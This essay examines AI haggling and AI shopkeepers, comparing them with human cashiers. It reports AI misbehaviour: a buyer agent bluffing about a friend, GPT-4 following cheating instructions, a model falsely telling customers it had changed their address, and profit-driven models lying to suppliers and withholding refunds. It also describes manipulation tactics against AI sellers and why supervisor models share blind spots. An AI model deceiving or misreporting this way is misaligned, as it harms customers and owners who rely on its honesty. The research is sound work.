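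| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to state the lie. Someone writing a rule has to decide that a one should become a six, while someone turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program. In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar.

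The figure for the dial exaggerates the change somewhat. The researchers counted people as honest only if they chose the most accurate setting, and some of those who moved the dial one notch away may not have thought of this as lying. But Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, a summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as it allowed. They made up more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial, while only 5% of those who reported for themselves cheated at all.

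Telling Qwen to get the biggest possible discount is a little like turning the dial to profit, except that an AI buyer can get a discount honestly, while the program could increase earnings only by misreporting. A customer who gives this instruction hasn't asked the AI to lie, and may never find out whether it did.

A machine is also more likely than a person to follow instructions to cheat. The researchers had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for the model. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, although the humans earned more if they complied. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.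 The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may refuse more often.

An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best of the safeguards the researchers tried. A customer who wants the AI to lie won't add the ban, so the company that provides the AI buyer would have to.

An AI buyer may also bluff without being told to. Qwen told the e-reader's seller that the customer and a friend would order together if the price was right. If the friend did not exist, this was a small lie of the kind human hagglers also tell. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, found that training agents only to maximise their own gain made them deceive more, even though the training did not reward deception itself.

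People also approve of deception more when a machine negotiates for them. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 Americans to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house. Half rated tactics they might use themselves, and half rated tactics they might let a bot use for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval of deceptive tactics averaged 3.86 for people negotiating themselves and 4.17 for those using a bot. The gap came mainly from inexperienced negotiators, who probably also have the most to gain from an AI buyer.

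The difference is small, and the researchers defined deception broadly. Their scale included both denying information one knows to be true and hiding one's real bottom line, which most hagglers would consider fair. Earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues, which Mell and colleagues discuss, even found that people treated others more fairly when they programmed an agent to act for them. Planning ahead may make people think about fairness, while distance from the other side may make deception easier, so the result could depend on how the customer instructs the agent.

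*We're more willing to use deceptive tactics* (Young, 2020) describes another experiment, in which 190 people negotiated with a bot for ten minutes. Those who faced a tough bargainer became more willing to use deception next time, and those who faced a fair one became less willing. Whether the bot was nice or nasty made no difference. A shop that bargains hard with AI buyers might therefore encourage customers to approve more deceptive instructions, even if it stays polite.

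### The burden on human staff

A customer who uses AI to deal with a shop's human staff reverses the usual imbalance. The customer can repeat a request with almost no effort, while the shop pays someone to read and answer every message. In November, Waigua Chupin, a shop that sells anime merchandise, posted a public notice asking customers not to have AI haggle repeatedly, because this was disrupting its customer service. The shop added that it understood the wish for a discount and welcomed friendly bargaining. A Beijing News reporter saw the notice on the shop's page (程, 2026, *“千问砍价”走红，有店铺发公告劝阻*).

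Half an hour of chat over the pan would cost the shop 30 yuan at the wage used earlier to value time on Taobao, about 1 yuan a minute. That is as much as the discount, and the shop pays it even when it refuses the discount. The true cost could be lower, because customer service staff often handle several chats at once, or higher, because wages have risen since.

This gives staff a reason to concede early. If a refusal is likely to lead to 20 more minutes of messages, a 10-yuan coupon may cost the shop less. But once shoppers learn that persistence earns a coupon, more of them will send an AI to ask for one, and the shop will pay for both the coupons and the staff time spent on chats.

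A pine-nut seller named Li told Zhejiang Online that AI customers sent long, repetitive messages and seemed to have no stopping point. They typed even faster than the shop's own AI, but long exchanges between the two didn't change the price. Li was fairly tolerant of them, reasoning that a shop with AI customer service could hardly object to AI customers.

One online trader sees a benefit, telling National Business Daily that an AI that speaks for a willing buyer can lead to a sale that both sides want. That is most plausible when the customer would otherwise have left without asking. When the customer would have paid full price, the shop gives up the discount and staff time without gaining a sale. If AI buyers become common, customers who don't use one will probably pay for part of these losses, as those who never haggle on Taobao already seem to.

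## How human cashiers turn requests down, and when they fail

Cashiers often don't have to judge doubtful requests, because few customers make them face to face and a cashier usually can't grant them alone. When staff do have to judge a customer's story, they are right only slightly more often than chance, and they often agree to requests they are free to grant. So human cashiers may be easier to fool than people assume when comparing them with AI shopkeepers.

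### One doubtful request in a staffed shop

Suppose a customer at the till of a chain store falsely claims that a manager promised him 20% off an $80 coffee machine yesterday. The discount would cost the shop $16.

The customer has to tell this lie to the cashier's face, perhaps with other customers listening. She sees a stranger and hears a short story. The till won't accept a lower price without a supervisor's code, so she calls the supervisor, who can phone the manager. One of them may remember the customer, or remember that the manager was away yesterday. If the cashier agrees and the story is false, she may have to explain herself. If he had claimed that the manager promised him the machine for free, she probably would have refused without calling anyone.

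Seven things in this shop could stop the request, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Filter | How it could stop the false claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person's presence | The customer is less willing to tell the lie | Good, from experiments with real money |
| Lack of authority | The cashier can't grant the discount alone | Strong in theory, with some support from shops |
| Context | Clothes, companions, the queue or a known face affect whether staff believe him | Clothes sway staff, but not reliably towards the truth |
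| Colleagues | Someone can ask the manager | Mixed, and partly from hospitals |
| Memory | Staff recall the customer or what happened yesterday | Weak for judging honesty |
| Personal liability | The cashier may get into trouble for agreeing | Little direct evidence |
| Common sense | Staff dismiss an absurd claim | Little direct evidence |

In the Zurich coin-tossing experiment, students cheated about three times as much on an online form as on a call with a researcher.

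### Judging whether the customer is lying

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. A typical statement lasted less than a minute, and in most of the experiments half the statements were lies. People judged about 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

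With that accuracy, a cashier's intuition would be nearly useless. Suppose 100 customers say that a manager promised them a discount, and 10 are lying. The cashier would turn away about 5 of the liars, but also about 35 of the 90 honest customers. Only 12% of the people she turned away would be liars, compared with 10% of everyone who asked.

A human cashier would probably turn away fewer honest customers and fewer liars, because nobody has told her to look for lies. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and people who narrowly avoided fraud, notes that people usually assume others are truthful until something noticeable makes them suspicious. This habit is sensible when most customers are honest, but it lets through liars who seem ordinary.

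Seeing a customer's face does very little to help a cashier detect lies. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, accuracy was about 50.5% for people who watched video without sound, 53% for those who only listened and 54% for those who did both. People who saw only the speaker's face could barely tell lies from truths. People who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and no worse than those who had both picture and sound. An AI shopkeeper that receives only text therefore loses little useful evidence of lying, even if it loses the deterrent effect of a human listener.

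Watching for nervousness can also mislead staff. People judging whether speakers were telling the truth believed 57% of statements from speakers with little reason to convince them, but only 53% from speakers with a stronger reason. An honest customer who badly needs a refund may therefore look more suspicious than a relaxed liar.

People might fail to spot lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. A large analysis described in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* supports the second explanation. Of 158 behavioural signs that researchers had studied, nearly 75% had no relation to lying, and most of the rest had only a weak one.

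People's words are a somewhat better guide to whether they are lying than their demeanor, because liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more. The cashier would do better to ask which manager made the promise, and when, than to watch the customer's eyes. She can also check his answer.

Because staff catch so few lies by judgement, it matters how many customers lie. If 10 customers lie to a cashier who catches 47% of lies, about 5 succeed. If three times as many customers would lie to a machine, roughly the ratio in Zurich, the machine would have to catch 82% of the lies to let through the same number.

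### Clothes, familiar faces and photographs

The best evidence on context comes from a study of bus drivers. Mujcic and Frijters (2021), in *The Colour of a Free Ride*, sent testers onto public buses without money for the fare and recorded whether the drivers let them travel free. Drivers had only a few seconds to decide. The company's rules mostly discouraged free rides, but drivers agreed in close to two-thirds of 1,552 cases, according to Warwick Business School's *White passengers more likely to get a free ride, research shows*.

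Drivers let 72% of white testers ride free, but only 36% of black testers. In a working paper on the same experiment, Mujcic and Frijters report that when testers wore army uniforms, drivers accepted 97% of the white testers and 77% of the black testers. Black testers in business clothes did about as well as white testers in casual clothes. A uniform is poor evidence that someone can't pay, and a dishonest passenger can put one on. Relying on context can therefore make staff both easier to fool and unfair to honest customers.

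When the researchers showed drivers photographs of the testers and described the situation, 86% said they would let the black tester ride, more than double the share who actually did. A shop therefore can't rely on its staff's own accounts of how they handle doubtful requests.

The bus experiment doesn't show how companions or a queue affect staff. A queue might embarrass the customer into silence, or it might give the cashier a reason to agree quickly.

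People are only slightly better at detecting lies from someone familiar. In experiments that compared the two directly, people correctly judged 55.9% of statements as truths or lies if they had already seen or heard the speaker, and 52.3% if they had not. Bond and DePaulo also found signs that people are more inclined to believe familiar speakers. Familiarity may protect a shop more by discouraging regular customers from trying to deceive staff they will see again.

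Even with a photograph, cashiers may misjudge whether a card belongs to the shopper. The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit* describes a test in which six supermarket cashiers knew to look out for fraudulent credit cards. Forty-four students posed as shoppers, using photo cards. The cashiers accepted 64% of the cards whose photograph showed someone similar to the student, and 35% of those showing someone quite different. They also rejected 14% of the valid cards. One of the researchers expected cashiers to catch even less fraud outside an experiment.

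### Asking a colleague, and callers who pretend to be one

When staff call a manager, the manager may grant the request. In Vienna, managers agreed every time staff consulted them, but those testers had only asked for a lower price. A manager who hears about the coffee machine can say whether anyone made the promise.

A second opinion is most useful when the person giving it has independent information. A supervisor who only hears the customer's story again might do no better than the cashier. When Claudius passed on the forged board minutes at the Wall Street Journal, Seymour Cash had little else to judge them by.

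Asking a superior also fails if the fraudster is pretending to be that superior. A caller may claim to be from head office and tell a clerk to pay an urgent bill with cash from the till. The success rate is hard to estimate because shops have little reason to publicise these calls, whether or not their staff obeyed.

Two hospital experiments show how much the setting can matter. In a study published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown caller posing as a doctor told 22 nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital policy prohibited such orders by telephone, but 21 nurses were on their way to obeying before the researchers stopped them. In a 1977 experiment by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give an excessive dose. The experiments differed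 in several ways, so they don't show how much of the drop in compliance came from being able to talk to colleagues.

People can also abandon common sense during a long conversation with someone who claims authority. In 2004, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded an assistant manager at a McDonald's in Kentucky to detain and strip-search a young employee. He claimed to have the restaurant's manager on the line as well, and he kept the ordeal going for hours.

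### Why it can help to be unable to agree

Even a convincing customer can't get a lower price from a cashier who has no power to change it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer who visibly can't concede leaves the other side to choose between accepting the terms and walking away. One way to arrange this is to negotiate through an agent who can't change their instructions, which is roughly what a shop does when it employs a cashier.

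Suppose the shop paid $50 for the coffee machine and the customer would pay up to $90. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. If the customer knows the cashier can go down to $60, he has good reason to threaten to leave, because the shop would still make $10 by giving in. But if he knows she can't go below $80, a threat can't get him a lower price than that, and he is still better off paying $80 than going without. Giving the cashier less power to discount can therefore earn the shop $30 instead of $10.

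A limit on a cashier's authority to lower prices discourages haggling only if the customer knows about it. If he thinks she can lower the price, he may still spend ten minutes trying to persuade her.

A fixed price also loses some sales. A customer who would pay only $70 leaves without buying, although the shop could have made $20 at that price. *Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) examines whether recovering such sales makes haggling worthwhile. Haggling can let a shop charge eager customers more while still selling to reluctant ones, but it also encourages eager customers to hold out for a lower price.

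If the highest price a customer will accept is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, a fixed price of $50 produces a sale half the time. The shop then takes in an average of $25 per customer, ignoring the cost of the goods.

Now suppose the shop asks $60 and, if the customer refuses, offers $40 half the time and nothing otherwise. If customers bought at $60 whenever they could accept that price, 40% of them would do so. Another 20% would be willing to pay between $40 and $60, and half of those would get the lower offer. The shop would take an average of

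0.40 × $60 + 0.20 × 0.5 × $40 = $28

This looks better than the fixed price. But customers who know about the second offer will buy at once only if that gives them a larger expected gain than waiting:

v − 60 > 0.5 × (v − 40), or v > 80

Only 20% of customers now pay $60. Another 40% refuse it and hope for $40, which half of them get. The average takings are

0.20 × $60 + 0.40 × 0.5 × $40 = $20

The shop therefore earns less than it would with a fixed price. If it always came down to $40, every customer who wanted the product would refuse the first price, and the shop would take an average of $24.

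Riley and Zeckhauser proved that no haggling strategy beats the best fixed price if the seller can commit to a strategy in advance, buyers know what it is, and buyers care only about their average gain. The last condition matters because a buyer who fears losing the product may pay more to avoid that risk. *When to Haggle* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2001) showed that haggling can benefit the seller when buyers have this fear.

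Sellers can be firm more easily when they have other customers. Suppose a shop has one item to sell, customers' valuations vary as in the example above, and bringing in each new customer costs $1. In Riley and Zeckhauser's model, the shop should ask the last possible customer for $50, but if many more customers can still come, it should ask for about $90.

Commitment to a fixed price is the hardest condition to meet. Riley and Zeckhauser suggest that large stores with reputations can keep to one more easily than a country antique dealer who may never see the customer again. The lower rate of discounts at larger firms in Vienna is consistent with this, although the researchers there attributed the difference mainly to monitoring problems.

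Riley and Zeckhauser also note that a seller might do best by claiming that prices are fixed and then lowering them to save a sale, as long as customers don't find out. A chain whose AI made such exceptions would have trouble hiding them once customers started sharing screenshots.

### How often staff give discounts

Shoppers who ask human staff for a discount often succeed. Schraer (2018), in *High street haggling getting harder*, reports a British poll of more than 1,500 people with an average success rate of 42%, down from 55% two years earlier. American figures come from surveys by the consumer group Consumer Reports. Consumerist's *Can You Actually Haggle On Price Of New TV Or Laptop?* (2017) describes those for electronics, and AARP's *10 Products and Services You Should Always Negotiate* describes those for mattresses.

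| Who asked | Share of buyers who asked | Success rate among those who asked | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers in Vienna shops, 2013–14 | – | 40% | 10% |
| British high-street shoppers, 2018 | – | 42% | – |
| US buyers of electronics in shops, reported in 2017 | 16% | 64% | $81 |
| US mattress buyers, 2024 | 22% | 60% | $258 |

The surveys probably overstate how often an ordinary request succeeds. Shoppers choose when to ask, and people who answer polls about saving money may be better at haggling than most. Testers in Vienna asked because it was their job, so their 40% success rate may be a better guide. None of these figures measures how staff respond to false stories.

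Some discounts are store policy rather than failures by staff. A former employee of a large DIY store told MoneySavingExpert (2013), a British consumer website, that the store had instructed staff to give 10% off to anyone who asked. In the site's poll that year, people who haggled at the DIY chains Homebase and B&Q succeeded 73% and 70% of the time. The rate at the supermarket Asda was 51%, though this was probably for items such as electrical goods and garden furniture. A store with that policy lets cashiers give a small, fixed discount without having to believe the customer's reasons for asking.

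Shops can afford such leniency because most customers never ask. In the electronics survey, 16% of in-store buyers asked and 64% of those succeeded, so only about one buyer in ten got a reduction. Newser's *Why Americans Are Giving Up on Haggling Over Prices* (2026) reports that David Hunsaker of Indiana University found that 95% of American adults in five studies passed up a chance to negotiate. It lists the limited authority of sales staff among the reasons. Hunsaker told Quartz that, on average, people considered negotiating worthwhile only if it would save them 21% to 36%. If a machine makes asking almost effortless, customers may ask for much smaller discounts.

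### Staff who give goods away

Fear of punishment gives a cashier a reason to be careful, but sometimes a weak one. Agreeing to the coffee-machine discount avoids an argument now and only risks trouble later, and it is the shop that loses the $16. The bus drivers' generosity suggests that a rule has limited effect when it is easy to break and enforcing it means disappointing someone face to face.

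Some staff willingly give friends free or discounted goods without permission, for example by not scanning everything in the basket. This is called sweethearting. In *Service Sweethearting* (2012), Michael Brady, Clay Voorhees and Michael Brusco surveyed service workers and customers and found that customers who benefit report greater satisfaction and loyalty. A shop's satisfaction scores can therefore rise because its employees are giving away its goods. Riley and Zeckhauser mention collusion between sales staff and buyers as one of the problems that fixed prices help to solve, but a fixed price doesn't stop a cashier from leaving an item unscanned.

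An AI shopkeeper has an advantage over human staff because it has no friends to favour. It can still be too generous, but it may be as generous to strangers as to regular customers.

Return fraud gives human staff a different problem. A customer may ask for a refund on a dress already worn to a party, or on a drill stolen from the shelf. The cashier can't tell from the customer's manner whether anyone paid for the drill, but a receipt or a record of its serial number may show it. The losses are hard to measure, because a successful fraud looks like an ordinary return in the shop's accounts.

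### Comparing people and machines

No published study seems to have compared how human and AI sellers with the same power over prices respond to the same tactics. In the closest comparisons, people and language models judge whether statements are true, and neither sells anything.

In Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024), people judged statements correctly 50% to 53% of the time. They rated 59% to 64% of the statements as true, while the language models rated 67% to 99% as true. OpenAI's GPT-4 also didn't flag deception unless the researchers asked it to judge whether someone was telling the truth. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that greater capability alone did not solve such problems.

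Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, was generally much less accurate than people at judging honesty in the 12 studies reported in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025). Its best result was 57.7%, for statements about feelings towards friends, and its accuracy fell to about 16% on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. The studies used more than 19,000 AI personas (Michigan State University, 2025), but these were all versions of one model, so their large number is little evidence of how other models would perform.

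Newer models may judge better, and a seller doesn't have to rely on judgement alone. A fair comparison would give clerks and AI shopkeepers the same price limits, sales records and access to a manager. Testers would then make the coffee-machine claim to both, sometimes after a manager had promised the discount. Some claims would have to be true, because a seller could reject every false one by refusing everybody.

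## Why language models agree to bad deals

Language models agree to bad deals mainly because developers train them to be helpful, and because they usually know nothing about a customer beyond what the customer writes. In a recent test, five of seven models still kept to a clear rule under pressure, including some that readily gave up correct answers when a user disagreed. Models are less predictable when a policy leaves room for judgement. Making them tougher can cause other problems. In simulated shops, some models told to maximise profit have lied to suppliers and withheld refunds.

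### From a message to a lower price

A customer might falsely tell an AI shopkeeper that he is a regional manager and that head office has approved a price of $40 for the coffee machine in the earlier example. The machine sells for $80 and cost the shop $50.

The model receives a customer's message and the owner's instructions as a single text. Labels mark who wrote each part, and developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority over a customer's. Because this priority is learned, it can fail. An ordinary till stores prices separately from the conversation, so nothing a customer says to the cashier can change them.

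When a customer claims to be a regional manager, a cashier could ring head office or ask to see a staff badge, but a model can check the claim only with the tools its owner has given it. If those don't include a staff list, a real manager and an impostor can send the same message, and even a very intelligent model couldn't tell them apart.

Next, the model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. This process doesn't require it to compare the $40 price with the $50 cost. It may do so if its instructions mention the cost, but it may also accept the offer because a friendly acceptance looks like a helpful reply. If the model writes a command to change the price, the software carries it out and the shop loses $10.

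The loss has no consequences for the model, which has no job or wages to lose. A cashier who sold the machine for $40 might have to explain the sale to a manager, but the model's next reply will be just as generous unless someone adds the loss to the text it reads.

After the conversation, the model can use only the notes that the software saves and gives back to it. If notes are missing, the customer can start afresh. Notes can also mislead the model, and *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives examples from customer service. In one, an agent has notes of full refunds for lost parcels and extends these refunds to parcels that customers had signed for. In another, an agent has a note, taken from an online forum, that people who return many goods are cheats. It starts automatically refusing some refunds to anyone who has returned more than 15% of their orders, which can deny refunds to honest customers.

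### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to. It comes partly from how developers turn a model that can write into one people like to use.

In a common method, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A separate program, called a reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer a score r. It sets the scores so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

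1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then adjust the language model to write answers with higher scores, while keeping it fairly close to how it wrote before.

People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, or can't tell that it is wrong. Suppose that when a user is mistaken, people choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time and the one that corrects the user 45% of the time. The agreeable answer then scores higher by

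ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

The standard version of this training multiplies the odds that the model gives the agreeable answer by e^(0.20/β), where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, and a model that used to agree with mistaken users half the time will agree 88% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit in the model. Developers can counter it by rewarding accurate corrections.

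*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models trained on human preferences tend to agree with users who are wrong. It also cites an experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" was enough to make ten models abandon correct answers.

Anthropic suspects that training the AI to be helpful caused many of the problems in its office shop, and compares the AI's business decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice. The explanation is plausible, but the company didn't test it by comparing the AI with a model trained differently. Some of the shop's bad sales happened simply because the AI quoted prices without finding out what the goods cost.

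### Keeping a rule and giving up a fact

Basta and colleagues tested whether a model that gives way in an argument also breaks its employer's rules. Seven models played a support agent for an invented company. The agent was allowed to change the email address on an account only if the software reported that the customer had passed an identity check. Simulated customers asked for the change, then claimed authority, cited a source, said everyone agreed with them, or repeated the request.

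In a separate experiment, the same models answered exam questions, and a simulated user pressed them to change their answers. The user was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of pressure.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Changed the account without a valid check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro (OpenAI) | At most 25% | Never |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | Never |
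| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 96–100% | Never |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 53–81% for the three Ministral models | Never |
| Ministral 8B | As above | 1.3% |
| Ministral 3B | As above | 8.6% |

Llama gave up nearly every correct answer but never broke the rule. The five models that never broke it also granted at least 98% of requests from customers who had passed the check, so they weren't refusing everybody. The rule probably helped because the models only had to read whether the check had succeeded instead of judging the customer's story.

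The smallest model, Ministral 3B, was vulnerable mainly to claims of authority. It changed the address in 36% of the conversations in which an unverified customer claimed expertise, and in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B would have scored quite well if a shop counted only unauthorised changes, but it refused about half of the customers who had passed the check and told another 20% that it had changed their address when it hadn't.

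Each of the five reliable models was tested in 960 conversations without a valid check. A model that broke the rule about 0.3% of the time would still have roughly a 5% chance of a perfect record, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it would break the rule about 300 times. The real uncertainty is greater because all the conversations came from 30 versions of one scenario.

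The perfect records also don't show that these models could tell a real notice from a fake one. The result of the identity check reached the model as a labelled line within the customer's opening message, and the simulated customers never tried to imitate that line.

A good seller has to accept true claims as well as reject false ones. To measure this in the exam experiment, Basta and colleagues used a statistic called d′:

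d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well a model tells correct challenges from wrong ones. H is the share of correct challenges that the model accepts, F is the share of wrong challenges that it accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A seller that accepts 84% of correct challenges and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1, and so does one that accepts 50% of correct challenges and 16% of wrong ones. The second seller is stricter but no better at telling them apart. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the Ministral models scored below 0.9. The researchers couldn't reliably estimate Llama's score because it accepted almost every challenge.

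Citing a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of the seven models more likely to give way, and made four worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. More forceful wording had little effect, though the GPT-6 models gave way less often to stronger statements. Models were most likely to give way at the first challenge. The simulated users gave up after three to five messages and never developed a new argument, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the Wall Street Journal's experience, where one reporter needed more than 140 messages.

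### When the policy is unclear

Shop policies are often vague. A shop may accept returns of "unworn" shoes without saying whether walking around the living room in them counts as wearing them. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests language models on ambiguous retail policies like this one, using simulated customers with different personalities.

Agents refused requests least often when told to be very helpful and most often when told to be direct, whichever model the researchers used. Instead of refusing, some models gave more full or partial refunds, while others passed more cases to a person. An owner who rewrites an AI's instructions to make it sound friendlier may therefore change how many refunds it gives, even if the refund policy stays the same.

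### Anger, sadness and the price

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing emotion gets a buyer a lower price. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 played buyer and seller in all nine pairings. They bargained over 20 items, including electronics, furniture and vehicles, priced from $50 to $5,000. The sellers received no instructions about emotion.

Some buyers received none either, and others kept up a single emotion throughout. A third group switched between seven emotional states, including neutral. To develop the switching strategy, the researchers tried many sequences of emotions on a seller, kept the ones that got the best results and combined them into new ones.

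Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted often got bigger reductions than buyers without instructions about emotion. Among the sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, DeepSeek-V3.1 conceded more to sadness and fear, and Gemini-2.5-Pro barely reacted to any fixed emotion. Buyers who changed emotions during the negotiation got lower prices from all three. However, negative emotions also made negotiations more likely to end without a sale.

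In one series of tests, the buyer's average saving rose from 11.4% after one round of improvement to 41.7% after five, and then levelled off. Long and colleagues developed and tested the strategies against the same sellers, so the strategies might work less well on an unfamiliar one. But a chain that uses one AI in all its branches could still be at risk, since a buyer who perfected a strategy in one branch would meet the same seller in the others.

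The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the paper defines savings in two ways: as the reduction from the seller's opening price in its description of the experiment, and as the share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost that the buyer wins in its mathematical appendix. For an item priced at $100 that cost the seller $60, a saving of 41.7% would mean a final price of about $58 under the first definition and $83 under the second. The buyers were also language models instructed to feel a given emotion, and real customers may express anger or sadness quite differently.

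### Selling below cost

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain with one another over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost, and was told not to sell below that cost. For each product, the buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

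Every model sometimes broke the rule against selling below cost. The rate of such sales ranged from 0.31% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Violations were most common when the buyer couldn't afford the wholesale cost. In those negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B's rate reached almost 18.5%, and o4-mini broke the rule only there. The sellers had both numbers and a plain instruction, so missing information can't explain these failures. A buyer's plea of a tight budget may have overridden the instruction, or the weaker models may have failed to track the numbers.

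Weak sellers also gave bigger discounts in sales that stayed within the rules. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got an average of 6% off the retail price when it bought from a copy of itself. When it bought from the older GPT-3.5, it got 17% off and paid 14% less in total. The paper describes this as the seller earning 14% less, which refers to revenue. Because the seller's costs stay the same, profit falls by more. If goods that cost $80 sell for $86 instead of $100, revenue falls by 14% and profit by 70%. A weak buyer facing a strong seller lost much less, paying at most about 2% more.

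The models that resisted discounts most firmly didn't always make the most profit. OpenAI's o3 was the best at keeping its price up but completed relatively few sales. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5, by combining good prices with frequent sales. A shop that tests only whether its AI resists discounts could choose one that loses too many sales.

### Why a supervising model can make the same mistakes

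A shop can have a second language model, a supervisor, approve each concession the shopkeeper model makes, but this works best if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly accept 10% of customers' false claims. If their mistakes are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of false claims will get past both. If 70% of the claims that fool the shopkeeper also fool the supervisor, 7% will get through.

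Anthropic found that Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive of its office shop, had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, the shopkeeper, which it said made sense because both ran on the same underlying model. Two copies of a model have the same training, so a message that persuades one is likely to persuade the other.

A supervisor model from a different developer would probably share fewer of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Long and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave way to different emotions, so a message that won over one might fail with the other. But the changing strategies in their experiment worked on all the models. And if neither the shopkeeper nor the supervisor can look up who works at head office, using two different models won't help them detect someone posing as the regional manager.

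### Would better models and instructions solve it?

Many developers would argue that these faults are temporary, and good evidence supports them. Larger Qwen models bargained better than smaller ones in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The GPT-6 models were much better than the others at telling a valid correction from a false one. In Anthropic's office shop, newer models, better tools and firmer procedures largely ended loss-making weeks, although the company made these changes together and can't say exactly how much each contributed. It reports that the AI became much better at dealing with honest customers but was still easy to trick because it remained too eager to please.

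Instructions can also change how hard a model bargains. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 negotiations between language models and assigned different personalities to the buyers and sellers. The product cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer would pay up to 60. Sellers with no assigned personality got about 48 on average. Competitive sellers got 56, which doubled their margin from 8 to 16, while cooperative sellers got 44.

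The choice of model mattered too. As sellers, Claude 3.5 got more than the midpoint price of 50 in 68% of its negotiations, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 5%. All of these models are now old, but the experiment suggests that a seller's generosity depends partly on how its owner sets it up.

Making a model firmer is easier than making it more discerning. Basta and colleagues tested an instruction to re-check an answer when a user claimed status, and to change it only if the re-check or a sound argument supported the change. With this instruction, Llama gave way to 11% of users who claimed authority but were wrong, down from 97%. But it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections from users who claimed authority, down from 99%. If a shop's AI behaved the same way and received 90 true claims and 10 false ones, the instruction would stop about nine more false claims but turn away about 55 more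 honest customers.

The instruction made GPT-6 Luna stricter too, but no better at telling true corrections from false ones. Basta and colleagues conclude that improving this ability will probably take something beyond prompting, such as ways for a model to verify what users tell it.

Whether a better model would prevent a bad deal therefore depends on what caused it. A more capable model should make fewer arithmetic mistakes and lose track of its instructions less often. Training can also reduce its tendency to be too agreeable. But a better model still can't verify whether a manager promised someone a discount yesterday if nobody recorded the promise.

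### Hard bargainers that mislead

A model that pursues profit more single-mindedly might resist customers better, but it might also treat them worse. Some evidence comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine, finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers can write at any time to demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

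Scores on Vending-Bench have risen quickly. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's AI company, finished with an average of $35, and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can resist a haggling customer, because the model bargains only with suppliers. The simulation calculates its sales from the price, the season, the weather and similar factors.

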